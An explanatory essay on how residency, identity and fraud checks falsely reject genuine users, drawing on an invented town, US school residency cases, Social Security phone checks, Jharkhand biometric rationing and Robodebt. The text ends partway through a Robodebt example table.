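# When identity and fraud checks reject the people they are meant to serve

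## Turning "true resident" into a test a machine can apply

An organisation uses an eligibility check to decide whether a person is someone it means to serve. School districts check that pupils live within their boundaries, tax offices check that parents claiming a benefit live in the country, and election offices check that voters belong on the roll. Each wants to serve its *genuine users*, the people the service exists for, and keep out *impostors*, people who try to get the service without being entitled to it.

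A clerk at a counter cannot see where an applicant sleeps, and a program that receives a name and an address has even less information. The organisation therefore tests the *criterion*, the condition its designers care about, such as "lives here", through a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for it, such as an entry in a register, an electricity bill, or a car parked overnight in the right street. Proxies are useful because they usually agree with the criterion. When they disagree, the check can reject people it should have served, as when a tax authority infers from border records that a parent has emigrated, or when a check of the electoral roll strikes out some of the election officers who work on it.

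### An invented town

The town and numbers in this example are invented. The town's council offers a service only to "true residents" and asks a supplier for a system that admits them and nobody else. The supplier cannot program the phrase "true resident", so its engineers choose four signs that a computer can look up: a utility bill in the applicant's name at a local address, an entry on the electoral roll, a credit file that lists the address, and a car that a roadside camera has recorded in the town overnight. The program counts how many of these signs each applicant has, and the council must pick a *threshold*, the lowest count the system accepts.

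Ten thousand residents and 500 outsiders apply. The *base rate*, the share of impostors among everyone the system checks, is 500 in 10,500, or a little under 5%. Of the residents, 8,500 show all four signs, 1,000 show two and 500 show one. Of the outsiders, 100 show two (they own second homes in the town, so they have a bill and a credit file there) and 400 show one. The council can make a *false rejection*, which turns away a genuine user, or a *false acceptance*, which lets an impostor through.

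| Signs required | Residents rejected | Outsiders rejected | Outsiders admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Two | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Requiring four signs stops every outsider, which a council worried about fraud would presumably want. But the system then rejects 2,000 people, and 1,500 of them, or three in four, are residents.

That proportion depends heavily on the base rate. If 5,000 outsiders had applied instead of 500, with the same mixture of signs, the rule would have rejected 6,500 people, only 23% of them residents, even though it would have been just as accurate at recognising residents. So the council can infer little from a rejection alone about whether someone is an impostor unless it already knows roughly how many impostors apply, and it probably commissioned the system because it didn't know that.

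Lowering the threshold to two brings back 1,000 residents but also lets in the 100 second-home owners. Whether admitting ten residents justifies admitting one outsider depends on the town's priorities, which the supplier's engineers have no special competence to judge. The council can answer that question and set the threshold accordingly.

But the last 500 residents show only one sign each, and so do 400 of the outsiders. Any threshold that admits these residents also admits those outsiders, and by then the system admits everyone who applied. Weighing the signs instead of counting them would help if the two groups had different signs, since a car in the street overnight may be better evidence of where someone lives than a bill is. Suppose, though, that for every five residents whose only sign is an overnight car, there are four outsiders with the same sign, perhaps because they work night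 shifts in the town, and that the other signs divide in the same ratio. Then no formula can separate the two groups, because residents and outsiders with the same sign have identical files.

The fault in that case lies in the choice of signs. The program looked up every record correctly and applied the rule exactly as its engineers wrote it, but the rule does not express what the council meant. This is a *specification failure*, an error that arises because the test, even when it works as written, does not express the criterion. It differs from a misread number plate or a misspelt surname, which somebody can fix without changing the rule. Real data are messier, and a fifth sign might well separate some of the 500 from some of the 400. A good part of the disagreement about these systems is over an empirical question, namely how many of the real people they reject resemble the 1,000, whom a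 different threshold would accept, and how many resemble the 500.

Some residents fall short of the test because the records don't show where they live. A lodger pays his rent in cash to a landlady whose name is on every bill, and without bills or a lease his credit file has little in it. A family that arrived last month is not on the roll yet. A woman who has moved in with her father to nurse him has had no reason to change the name on his gas account, and her own credit file still lists her old flat. The registry withholds a judge's address because a defendant threatened her. The mayor lives in an official house, where the council receives the bills and owns the car. The system the council commissioned may therefore reject the mayor, whom any neighbour would call a true resident.

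These people mostly lack several signs at once. The lodger has no bill because he has no lease, and his credit file is thin partly because he has no bill. An engineer who assumed that the four signs fail independently would expect some residents to lack one sign but hardly any to lack three. In the invented town, nobody lacks exactly one. Adding more signs of the same kind wouldn't help the lodger, because he would lack those for the same reason.

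### What the law means by residence

Who counts as living in the town is itself hard to define, though everything so far has assumed that there is a fact of the matter and that the signs merely capture it badly. In *Districts Go on Offensive To Find Students Illegitimately Attending Schools*, Diegmueller (1992) described American school systems that were looking for pupils registered under false addresses, including a high school outside Chicago that had borrowed police methods. She quoted a Mr Walker, who found it increasingly hard to determine "what constitutes residency".

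The leading American case on residence and schooling is *Martinez v. Bynum*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1983. Roberto Morales, a US citizen, was born in McAllen, Texas, in 1969. His parents lived across the border in Reynosa, Mexico. In 1977 he moved in with his married sister in McAllen, mainly to go to school there. She looked after him but did not become his legal guardian. Texas law denied free schooling to a child who lived apart from a parent or guardian and was in the district "for the primary purpose" of attending its schools, so the McAllen district turned him down.

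The Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Powell wrote that the meaning of "residence" can vary with context but generally requires physical presence and an intention to remain. A genuine present intention is enough, he wrote, even without a plan to stay forever, since American families move often. Morales lost because the trial court had found that he meant to stay only until he finished his education. The Texas law was in some ways more generous than the traditional definition. The children of someone who came to work in the state for a year would qualify, and so would a child who came for six months for his health.

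Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that the majority had described something closer to *domicile*, the one place that the law treats as a person's permanent home. A person can have several residences, and acquires one through a well-settled connection that goes beyond mere lodging, without having to promise to stay indefinitely. Marshall argued that the majority's standard was too strict even for domicile. He cited a nineteenth-century congressional report on a Methodist clergyman posted to a congregation for two years, who may surely make his home there although he knows that he will leave. Morales had lived with his sister for five years by the time of the judgment.

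The justices agreed on where the boy slept, who looked after him and when he planned to go, but reached opposite conclusions about whether he was a resident. More data about him would not have settled it. Law and Border's *Does a Short Stay Establish a "Residence" for Immigration Law Purposes?* explains a further definition, from the American immigration statute, under which residence is a person's principal, actual dwelling place "without regard to intent". By that definition Morales would seem to have resided in McAllen all along. An engineer told to "admit residents" has to choose among these meanings, probably without noticing the choice.

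In Illinois, where the plate-reader case below took place, the General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0629* counts the residence of the person with legal custody as the pupil's residence, so the remaining question is where that adult lives. Elsewhere in the School Code, the General Assembly provides for a hearing if the district and the family disagree, at which the person who enrolled the child must present evidence. Illinois Legal Aid Online advises parents to show that the address is the intended "home base" for daily life, and warns that their own statements will not usually be enough.

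Like a computer, a hearing officer cannot observe an intention, so the law also uses proxies. The officer infers where someone's home base is from papers, habits and testimony, but the list of relevant facts stays open. A carer can explain why her father's name is on the gas bill, and the officer can decide that the bill proves nothing either way in her case. The invented town's system has no place for that explanation because the engineers limited the list to four facts.

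American constitutional law comes close to requiring the open list. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut statute on university fees. The statute treated certain students as non-residents if their legal address had been outside the state before they applied, and no later evidence could change this. The Court objected that the presumption was "irrebuttable" and so classified some real residents as outsiders, even though an old address is a reasonable proxy for coming from elsewhere. The same judgment allowed states to set criteria strict enough to make it "virtually certain" that people who had come only to study could not claim the lower fee. A state may therefore set strict criteria if genuine residents have some way to prove their residence. Morales's lawyers tried the *Vlandis* argument ten years later, but it failed because he could have rebutted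 the presumption if he had been a resident.

### How school districts check

American school districts have long verified residence with documents and home visits. Katy, a district in Texas, still asks for proof of residence dated within the previous 30 days, such as a utility bill, a lease or mortgage papers, according to Covering Katy News' *Controversial Katy ISD Residency Check Highlights Why School Districts Verify Student Residency*. District 75's *Residency Statement Form* is for parents who neither own nor lease the home they live in. The owner must complete it and attest that the family lives there, so it doesn't help a lodger whose landlord won't sign, and it is valid for only one school year. Illinois Legal Aid Online tells parents who have no driving licence or state identity card that there are other ways to prove an address.

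Home visits check more directly where a child lives, but they are more burdensome. *Modernizing student residency verification*, by the data company Thomson Reuters, summarises a webcast in which Tina Onassis, a residency officer in the Chichester School District, called the old door-to-door method "boots on the ground". That method used up staff time and could alienate families. In a June 2026 dispute in Katy, a family's attorney alleges that a head teacher and a school police officer entered a pupil's home while his guardian was out and asked to see his bedroom. The district has confirmed neither the entry nor the request, though Covering Katy News found no disagreement that the visit was a residency check. Seeing a child's bedroom is about as close as an official can get to observing where the child lives, but it is so intrusive that families might understandably prefer almost any proxy.

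Databases let a district check an address without going to the door. CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product, gathers public records and other data about people and addresses. According to *Residency Verification*, from Lincoln-Way District 210 in Illinois, the software cross-checks a parent's name and address against databases "such as utility companies". The invented lodger would fail this check, and what happens to him next depends on how the district uses the result. Under District 230's *Annual Residency Verification (ARV)*, families that CLEAR verifies submit no more paperwork, and the others prove their address with documents. In a testimonial in Thomson Reuters' *CLEAR for residency verification*, a superintendent reports that her district can run every pupil through the software in about 15 minutes and then needs papers from only about 50 families.

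In an arrangement like this, a failed match only flags a case for a person to review. The database can clear people but cannot exclude them, so a resident flagged by mistake has to spend an afternoon looking for a lease. A resident without a lease still hasn't proved where he lives, but a person is now reviewing his case. A testimonial on a vendor's page is weak evidence of accuracy, and this one includes no figure for outsiders who passed. It does show that a district can use a faulty proxy for residence without letting it make the final decision to exclude someone.

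### The car in Chicago

Alsip Hazelgreen Oak Lawn School District 126, in the Chicago suburbs, worked in the opposite order. NBC Chicago reported the case in March 2026, and Techdirt's *ALPR Tech Now Preventing Parents From Enrolling Their Kids In School* quotes much of that report (an ALPR is an automated licence-plate reader, a camera that records the plates of passing or parked cars with the place and time). Thalía Sánchez had bought a house in Alsip a little over a year earlier and wanted to send her daughter to the local school. She supplied her driving licence, utility bills, vehicle registration and mortgage statement. The district refused the enrolment, citing "license plate recognition software showing only Chicago addresses overnight" in July and August 2025. In an email that August, it accepted that she owned a house within its boundaries but told her that the plate data showed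 "that is not the place where you reside".

Sánchez said she had lent the car to a relative during those weeks. By the time NBC Chicago reported the case, about seven months after the email, the district had repeatedly refused her daughter.

The district had reason to want more than proof of ownership, because some families own a house in a district, live elsewhere and still enrol their children there. WBEZ, the Chicago public radio station, reported on a family that lived in the suburb of Lincolnwood and sent its children to a Chicago public school from 2014 to 2020. The parents owned several residential properties in the city through their real-estate company and put those addresses on the enrolment papers. Like the second-home owners in the invented town, they would have passed a check that stopped at proof of ownership every year. Thomson Reuters' *Building trust in public schools* also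 argues that AI tools have made it easy to falsify the licences and bills that parents submit. A district worried about both problems has good reason to look for evidence that does not come from the applicant.

But a photograph of a car shows only where the car was. To infer where the child lived, the district had to assume at least that Sánchez had the car on those nights, that she slept near it, and that the recorded nights were typical. Lending the car to a relative makes the first assumption false, and a night shift or a sick parent in the city would make the second false. The third is doubtful because Thomson Reuters, the vendor, describes the plate data as "ad hoc images collected randomly". If no camera ever passed her street in Alsip at night, the software would have shown only Chicago addresses, however often she parked at home.

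The only evidence that the car was on loan is Sánchez's word, and the district does not comment on individual cases. Her papers could not rule out that she lived elsewhere, but even if she was wrong about the dates, the plate records could not establish that she did.

Thomson Reuters, which sells CLEAR, now says much the same. It warns districts that plate data "should not be used as the sole basis" for an enrolment decision, because vehicles may be "borrowed, shared, or associated with temporary living arrangements". Sánchez had given the first of these explanations. It is unclear whether the warning was already there in August 2025, when the district wrote to her. The company's sales material is less cautious. The product page promises to "confirm true residency", and in March 2026 Techdirt quoted a passage from it that invited schools to find out where cars had been seen in order to establish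 "pattern of life information". A disclaimer on the same page, written with US credit-reporting law in mind, forbids customers to use the data to decide eligibility for credit, insurance, employment, government benefits or housing, but does not mention school enrolment.

School District 126's *Statement Regarding District Residency Verification Practices* (2026), which the superintendent issued on 12 March, says that roughly 200 districts in the Chicago area use the same technology, CLEAR. It describes CLEAR as one part of a longer process in which trained staff review the documents and no "single data source or automated system" makes the decision. That description may be accurate for the district's procedure in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the August email as NBC Chicago quoted it, which acknowledged the deed to the house and cited only the plate records against it. The staff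 may have had other grounds that they did not mention. If they had none, a person reviewed the case and still decided it on the proxy alone, and the words "sole basis" in the vendor's warning had little effect.

Other districts reach similar data through the police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, analysed millions of police searches of the camera network run by the company Flock Safety, and published the results in May 2026 in EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026). Buford City Schools in Georgia has about 6,000 pupils. Between January 2025 and March 2026 its school police ran more than 375 searches for which they gave residency verification as the reason. That was over half of all their plate searches in the period, and in the first three months of 2026 it was three-quarters. Some of the searches covered more than 5,800 camera networks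 across the country. A spokesperson defended the practice by saying that Buford is a "highly sought-after district" with a continuing problem of residency fraud. (Techdirt assumed that Flock also supplied the data in Alsip. A reader pointed out under the article that Flock had denied this to NBC.)

EFF's main complaint is about privacy, because a search meant to show whether a family lives in the right zone also reveals when its members go to the doctor or to worship. For judging error, it matters more how many families the Buford district turned away because of its searches, and how many of those families lived in Buford. Nobody has published either number, and the Buford figures count only searches. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 such searches in three months of 2025 and told EFF that they had looked only into cases where they already suspected a false form. They did not say what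 evidence they required for suspicion, or how many of the suspicions proved right. In the invented town, 1,500 of the 2,000 rejected people were residents by assumption. A real district can learn whether a family it rejected was resident only if someone keeps investigating after the refusal.

People who study such systems give four main explanations for why genuine users are rejected. The first is that any check strict enough to keep impostors out will also reject some genuine users. The second is that the system measures the wrong thing, so it can work exactly as designed and still turn away people who meet the criterion. The third is that any proxy fails once an organisation relies on it, however well it tracked the criterion before. The fourth is that institutions let the errors stand because the people who could correct them have little reason to.

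## The view that false rejections are the price of stopping fraud

Officials who investigate benefit fraud, and the companies that sell them identity checks, usually start with how much money is lost to fraud. The best-known American estimate is in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO compared a sample of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic with other federal databases and concluded that fraud had probably cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the total. The Department of Labor replied that the figure was likely too high. An earlier GAO report with the same main title extrapolated from the low end of the department's own fraud rate to estimate over $60 billion in fraud, and warned readers to treat that figure with caution.

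The states recovered very little of this money. By May 2023 they had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, a little over 1% of the lower end of GAO's estimate. This poor recovery is the main argument for checking people before payment. Talcove (2026), in *Protecting the Safety Net*, told a Senate subcommittee that agencies "pay and chase", and that by the time they investigate, the money has often gone abroad. Talcove runs LexisNexis Special Services, and LexisNexis has an interest in the matter because it sells identity checks to government. He also argues that "fraud steals twice", because an agency that has lost money adds paperwork and delays for everyone. If he is right, lax checks harm genuine users too, though later and less visibly.

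In the invented town, the council could reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. People who hold this view think real agencies are in the same position, so preventing fraud means rejecting some people falsely. They ask how many false rejections are worth accepting for the fraud prevented.

### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory has a standard answer. Suppose a check gives an official the probability *p* that an applicant is an impostor. Let C_A be the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the official accepts the applicant, the expected cost is *p* × C_A. If she rejects him, it is (1 − *p*) × C_R, because 1 − *p* is the chance that he was genuine. Rejecting is cheaper when

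(1 − *p*) × C_R < *p* × C_A,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_R / (C_R + C_A).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she should reject anyone who is more likely than not to be an impostor. If letting an impostor through is nine times as harmful as turning away a genuine user, the threshold for rejection falls to 10%. If turning away the genuine user is three times as harmful, it rises to 75%. Statisticians can estimate *p*, but weighing the two harms is the job of elected officials, as it was the town council's job.

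Both C_A and C_R depend on what happens after the decision. If the agency can't recover the money, C_A is higher and the threshold is lower. C_R is small for a claimant who can resolve the problem by taking a passport to a nearby office, but it may be the whole benefit for one who can't get there. An agency may therefore reasonably flag far more people for review than it would reject outright.

The value of *p* depends on the base rate, as it did in the invented town. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 applicants (1%) are impostors, a test that flags 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 5% of genuine users will flag 9,000 impostors and 49,500 genuine users. A flagged person then has only a 15% chance of being an impostor. Under the rule, the agency should reject everyone with a flag only if a false acceptance does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. That might well be true in a programme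 that pays out large sums at once, but the agency would still turn away eleven genuine users for every two impostors.

A more accurate test makes each flag more likely to be correct. Burris (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris*, told a House subcommittee that his company, Socure, catches up to 99% of fraud in some high-risk populations and verifies as many as 98% of legitimate applicants. These are a vendor's best results, and the two rates may not come from the same population. If both held for the same million people, the test would flag 9,900 impostors and 19,800 genuine users, so two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong. Burris also reports that international fraud rings sent between 2% and 12% of the applications to the government programmes that Socure studied. If 2% of applicants were impostors, about half the people flagged would be impostors. At 12%, the share would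 be 87%. A flag from the same product could therefore be a poor reason to refuse someone in one programme and a fairly good reason in another.

Burris asked the subcommittee not to treat security and access as a trade-off, calling them "the same objective, measured two different ways". Talcove also denies that legislators have to choose between them. They have a point, since a more accurate test can reduce both missed fraud and false rejections. But an agency with a better test still has to choose a threshold, and on Burris's own figures it would fail to verify at least one genuine applicant in fifty.

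At the same hearing, on 15 July 2026, GAO gave evidence that the government's own check is too weak. Tens of millions of Americans use Login.gov, a service run by the General Services Administration (GSA), to reach federal agencies online. An applicant photographs a state identity card. Outside services then check that the card is authentic, that its details belong to one person and match licensing records, and that the applicant owns the phone account. A woman whose phone contract is in her husband's name would presumably fail the last check. According to a GSA contract document from May 2025, described by Cruz Cain (2026) in *Identity Verification*, suspected fraudulent accounts had passed these checks at the level that is supposed to tie a user to a real identity. GSA's anti-fraud team investigated the accounts, found signs of fraud, and predicted that the attempts would become much more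 sophisticated.

The document shows that some impostors get through, but it is weak evidence of how often, because Cruz Cain did not give the number of accounts and GSA wrote it to justify buying another layer of verification. She also recalled that in 2024 nine agencies had reported technical problems with Login.gov, such as high failure rates and a lack of fraud controls. If both complaints were fair, moving the threshold to reduce one problem would make the other worse.

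### The telephone check at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American retirement and disability benefits, tried a stricter check in the spring of 2025. On 27 March an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that fraudsters made 40% of the calls asking SSA to change bank details. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025), the agency's actual figure was that 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved phone calls. That can be true even if very few callers are fraudsters. Anyone who believed the television version would have put *p* at 0.4, which is high enough to make a harsh check easy to justify.

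SSA first announced that nobody could claim benefits by phone, then backed down after protests and chose to use software to check phone claims for signs of fraud. The agency expected to flag perhaps 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or about 1.6%, according to a statement in The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). The checks began on 14 April, and staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days while the software ran.

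Less than four weeks later, Evangelista (2025), the official in charge of operations, asked the commissioner to end the hold. His memo, *Strengthening Identity Assurance*, which SSA later released under a freedom-of-information request, said the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%. He reported "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud" and said that none of the flagged cases had so far shown a high probability of it. Nextgov/FCW published slightly different figures six days after the memo, reporting that SSA had flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims and thought two were probably fraudulent.

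The threshold rule compares two kinds of mistake and leaves out the burden on people who pass the check. Here that burden was most of the problem, because staff held claims whether or not the software flagged them. If each hold had cost the claimant and the office only $1 between them, the holds would have cost $55,000 for each of the two suspected frauds. A false claim worth $2,000 a month would reach that sum in a little over two years, so the holds might just have broken even. At $10 a claim, which still seems low for three days' wait and the extra handling, each fraud would have had to be worth $550,000 for the holds to break even.

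The software may have missed frauds beyond the two it flagged as suspected, and some fraudsters may have stopped calling when they heard about the checks. Deterrence could be a reason to keep the hold, but missed fraud is not. AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* reported that SSA ended the hold on 17 May and continued to screen every telephone claim under narrower criteria. Pending claims for retirement and survivor benefits and Medicare had risen from 364,277 in September 2024 to 597,022 in April 2025, but the hold explains little of that increase because it began only in mid-April. A union official mainly blamed staff losses, and the agency pointed to the number of baby boomers turning 65.

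SSA had better grounds for checking changes to bank details. Until April 2025, its telephone staff could redirect someone's benefits after asking the caller to confirm some personal information (SSA OIG, *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff*, 2025). Criminals can buy that sort of information. Social Security News (2025), a blog, quotes an estimate by the inspector general's auditors that unauthorised changes in the last three months of 2023 diverted $2.2 million from about 1,197 people. By April 2025, SSA had yet to recover about $2 million of that.

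The new tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers between 29 March and 26 April, and SSA estimated that they had saved $19.9 million. *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that, according to a spokesperson, up to 72% of the people flagged had not resubmitted their requests, a strong sign in the spokesperson's view that many were not legitimate. The article points out that some might have been real people who gave up. As a rough check, the audit implies about 400 successful diversions a month in late 2023, whereas 72% of 20,000 is 14,400 people who did not resubmit. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the audit covered only one telephone service and counted only successes, and allegations of fraud have risen since 2023. Even so, if everyone who gave up was a fraudster, attempts would have outnumbered those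 earlier successes by about 36 to 1, so it seems more likely that a good many were genuine.

### Fingerprints for grain in Jharkhand

SSA never set up a comparison group, so nobody can say how its claimants would have fared without the check. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) did have a comparison group. It examines what happened in the Indian state of Jharkhand when people had to pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, to collect subsidised grain. The check used Aadhaar, the national identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph.

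The trial covered 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district). The state introduced the check first in 87 of them, and the other 45 served as the control group until they received it in May 2017. The researchers surveyed households in early 2017, before the control blocks had the check. They measured *leakage*, the gap between the grain the state sent to ration dealers and the grain households received from them.

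Leakage in the control areas was about 20%, and the biometric check by itself did not reduce it. The check did make collecting grain more costly and kept some genuine recipients from getting any, especially in vulnerable groups. It had few impostors to catch, because at most 3% of ration cards were fake. The dealers were taking the grain, either by giving people less than their ration or by recording sales that never happened. A fingerprint scan confirms that the right person came to the shop, but the dealer can still give her four kilos when she is owed five.

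The abstract nevertheless reports that corruption fell, and that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Corruption fell when the state introduced a second measure, *reconciliation*, which applied everywhere from July 2017. Officials used the electronic sales records to work out how much undistributed grain each dealer should still have, and deducted it from the next delivery. According to these records, the average dealer in the areas that had started first was holding more than 77 quintals (7.7 tonnes), about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of it. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people in those areas received nothing, and over four months households bore 49% of the cut in deliveries. After dealers and cardholders complained, the state suspended the policy until August 2018.

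Muralidharan and colleagues treat this as evidence of a trade-off between corruption and exclusion. Drèze and his co-authors object in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the randomised comparison showed only "pain without gain", as they had already concluded from their own survey of 890 households. The drop in leakage appears in a before-and-after comparison and largely faded within three months. They think the state recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier and made cardholders bear much of the loss. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that reconciliation might have worked without hurting recipients if dealers had started with a clean slate, a suggestion Drèze considers very speculative.

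The two sides nearly agree about the biometric check alone, since Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the trial is consistent with some harm to beneficiaries and no reduction in fraud. If households bore about half of the cut made under reconciliation, dealers must have borne the rest, so leakage did fall for a while. That is a real trade-off, but a terrible one, and the evidence for it is weaker than a randomised result.

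The check alone, by contrast, excluded genuine recipients without reducing leakage. Surveys from the 2000s put leakage in Jharkhand at 80% to 85%. Drèze credits the later improvement to reforms that came before the check, such as computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements, many of which also reduced exclusion. An economist who holds the threshold view could accept this and say that the state chose a bad check. Even so, an agency needs evidence that its check stopped some fraud before it can defend the false rejections as necessary.

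### Burdensome procedures as a filter

Some economists defend burdensome procedures even where they catch no impostors. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tiresome procedure, which economists call an *ordeal*, can direct help to the people who need it most. People will go through it only if the benefit is worth more to them than the trouble, so those with little need drop out and the agency doesn't have to measure anyone's need.

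Suppose a programme requires applicants to visit an office. A well-off retiree values the benefit at $50 and her morning at $60, so she stays at home. A poorer man values the benefit at $200, and the trip costs him $30 in time and bus fares, so he goes. The requirement has sorted these two correctly. But a housebound woman who also values the benefit at $200 would have to pay $250 for a taxi and someone to accompany her. She stays at home too, and the agency cannot tell her apart from the retiree in its records. The argument for requiring the visit holds when the visit is no harder for people in need, but fails when the difficulty rises with need faster than the value of the benefit does.

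The second pattern is common in the cases above. Kathleen Romig, a Social Security specialist at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, worried that SSA's rule on bank details would send millions of people to distant offices that many of them would struggle to reach. In Jharkhand, Drèze and his co-authors found that the biometric check was hardest on widows, the elderly and manual workers. Manual workers' rough fingerprints may not scan, and hard manual work is a plausible sign of poverty.

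Retirement benefits in the United States depend on a person's work record and age, so a comfortable retiree who gives up because of the ordeal has lost something she was entitled to, however little she needed it. A procedure that tires out an elderly claimant also may not hinder a fraud ring at all. Burris described a ring that created 24,148 synthetic identities and made 35,894 applications in about 30 days. Another online form would take a group like that almost no effort. A compulsory visit in person would be much harder for it, which is the best argument for requiring one, but the housebound woman can't make that visit either.

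### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold rule gives the right answer if the official has the right *p* for the person in front of her, but an average *p* can be badly wrong for that person. Suppose that one in ten of the million applicants in the earlier example has few records, like the lodger in the invented town. Impostors are as common in this group as elsewhere, and the test flags 90% of them in both groups. But it flags 41% of genuine users with few records and 1% of other genuine users. Overall, it still flags 5% of genuine users, or 49,500 people.

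| | Impostors flagged | Genuine users flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few records | 900 | 40,590 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 8,100 | 8,910 | 48% |
| All applicants | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

An agency that puts C_A at nine times C_R has a threshold of 10%. Since 15% of the people it flags are impostors, it rejects everyone it flags. By its own rule, that is the right decision for most applicants but wrong by a wide margin for people with few records, who make up over four-fifths of the genuine users it rejects. The agency could correct this if it knew who belonged to that group and how often they were genuine, but like the school districts, it would have to follow up on its own flags to find out.

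C_R also varies from person to person. In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled ration cards not linked to Aadhaar and described them as fake. Official totals ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Muralidharan and colleagues found that most of these cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its card, died that September after prolonged hunger. A month's grain costs the state the same whoever receives it, but that price does not measure the harm of refusing grain to her family.

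Fraud losses appear in an agency's accounts, or at least in an auditor's estimate. But the person turned away bears most of the cost of a false rejection, and many organisations never count those rejections. An agency that leaves C_R out of the calculation in effect sets it to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so under the rule, the agency should reject anyone who has any chance of being an impostor.

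## The view that the system measures the wrong thing

The threshold rule starts from *p*, the chance that an applicant is an impostor. Agencies seldom know *p*, so they instead use the chance of something they can count, such as a mismatch between two databases. Researchers who study measurement think this substitution causes much of the harm. Before an official sets a threshold, somebody has already decided what the score stands for, perhaps without realising it.

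In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) took this argument from psychology, education and political science and applied it to computer systems. They call a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as social class or a teacher's effectiveness, a *construct*. Legitimacy is a construct, and a proxy is the simplest way to measure it. They argue that many of the harms people find in automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure, which designers overlook because they stop distinguishing the two. They base this on a handful of well-known cases and did not count how often a bad choice of measure is to blame compared with, say, a misspelt name, so their evidence supports little more than "many".

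*Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for data scientists, lists "what events to predict" among the "somewhat subjective decisions" that take up most of the job.

Take the concept of a fraudulent claimant. To commit benefit fraud, a person must say something false or hide something true, get money she isn't entitled to as a result, and know what she is doing. An agency's databases hold what she said and what her employer reported, but nothing about what she knew. The agency can go wrong in three separate ways:

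- It can choose a proxy that means something else, as when a mismatch in the records stands for a lie.
- It can train a program on past cases whose labels record that somebody suspected fraud, though nobody proved it.
- It can choose a proxy that works for most claimants but fails for one group.

### Construct validity

Suppose the agency marks a claimant as fraudulent whenever the tax records show more income than she declared. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement like this captures the concept its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which the agency can check.

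A test can have *face validity*, meaning that its results look plausible, and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This system's results look plausible because people who hide wages will usually show a gap in the records.

*Content validity* is how fully a measure covers the concept it is meant to measure. The agency first has to define fraud, because one official may use the word for any overpayment and another only for deliberate deceit. Then it has to check that the measure covers everything in that definition and nothing else. The gap in the records doesn't show what the claimant knew, and it can include her employer's typing errors. The agency also has to check how the measure relates to fraud. If it assumes that a bigger gap makes fraud more likely, a payroll clerk who types an extra zero can make an honest claimant look like the most likely fraudster on the list.

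*Convergent validity* means that the measure agrees with another one already known to be sound, such as the findings of investigators who interviewed both claimant and employer. Agreement with a second database would prove little if both copied the same payroll file. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure does not track something else by accident. The gap fails this test if it mostly picks out people with irregular hours.

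*Predictive validity* depends on how well the measure matches facts outside it. The claimants it flags should, for example, be more likely than others to have undisclosed bank accounts. *Hypothesis validity* is whether the measurements support substantial claims that researchers want to test about fraud, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that it is hard to separate from predictive validity. If measured fraud doubled in the month the agency redesigned its form, a confusing form would be a better explanation than a real increase in fraud. *Consequential validity* covers the effects of acting on the results. If honest claimants turn down casual shifts for fear of an accusation, the measure has done harm that no accuracy figure would show.

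A measure should first produce the same result each time if the person's circumstances haven't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a fault that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window starting on the date of the claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window. The system would then treat her monthly wage as £2,000 and cut her benefit. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the window a few days and rerunning the calculation.

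### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest large example of a proxy that measures the wrong thing. The Department of Human Services ran it in various forms from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. By law, a recipient's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight. The department didn't have fortnightly figures from employers, but the tax office had her annual total. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income for each one.

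Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| On benefits | No | Yes |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

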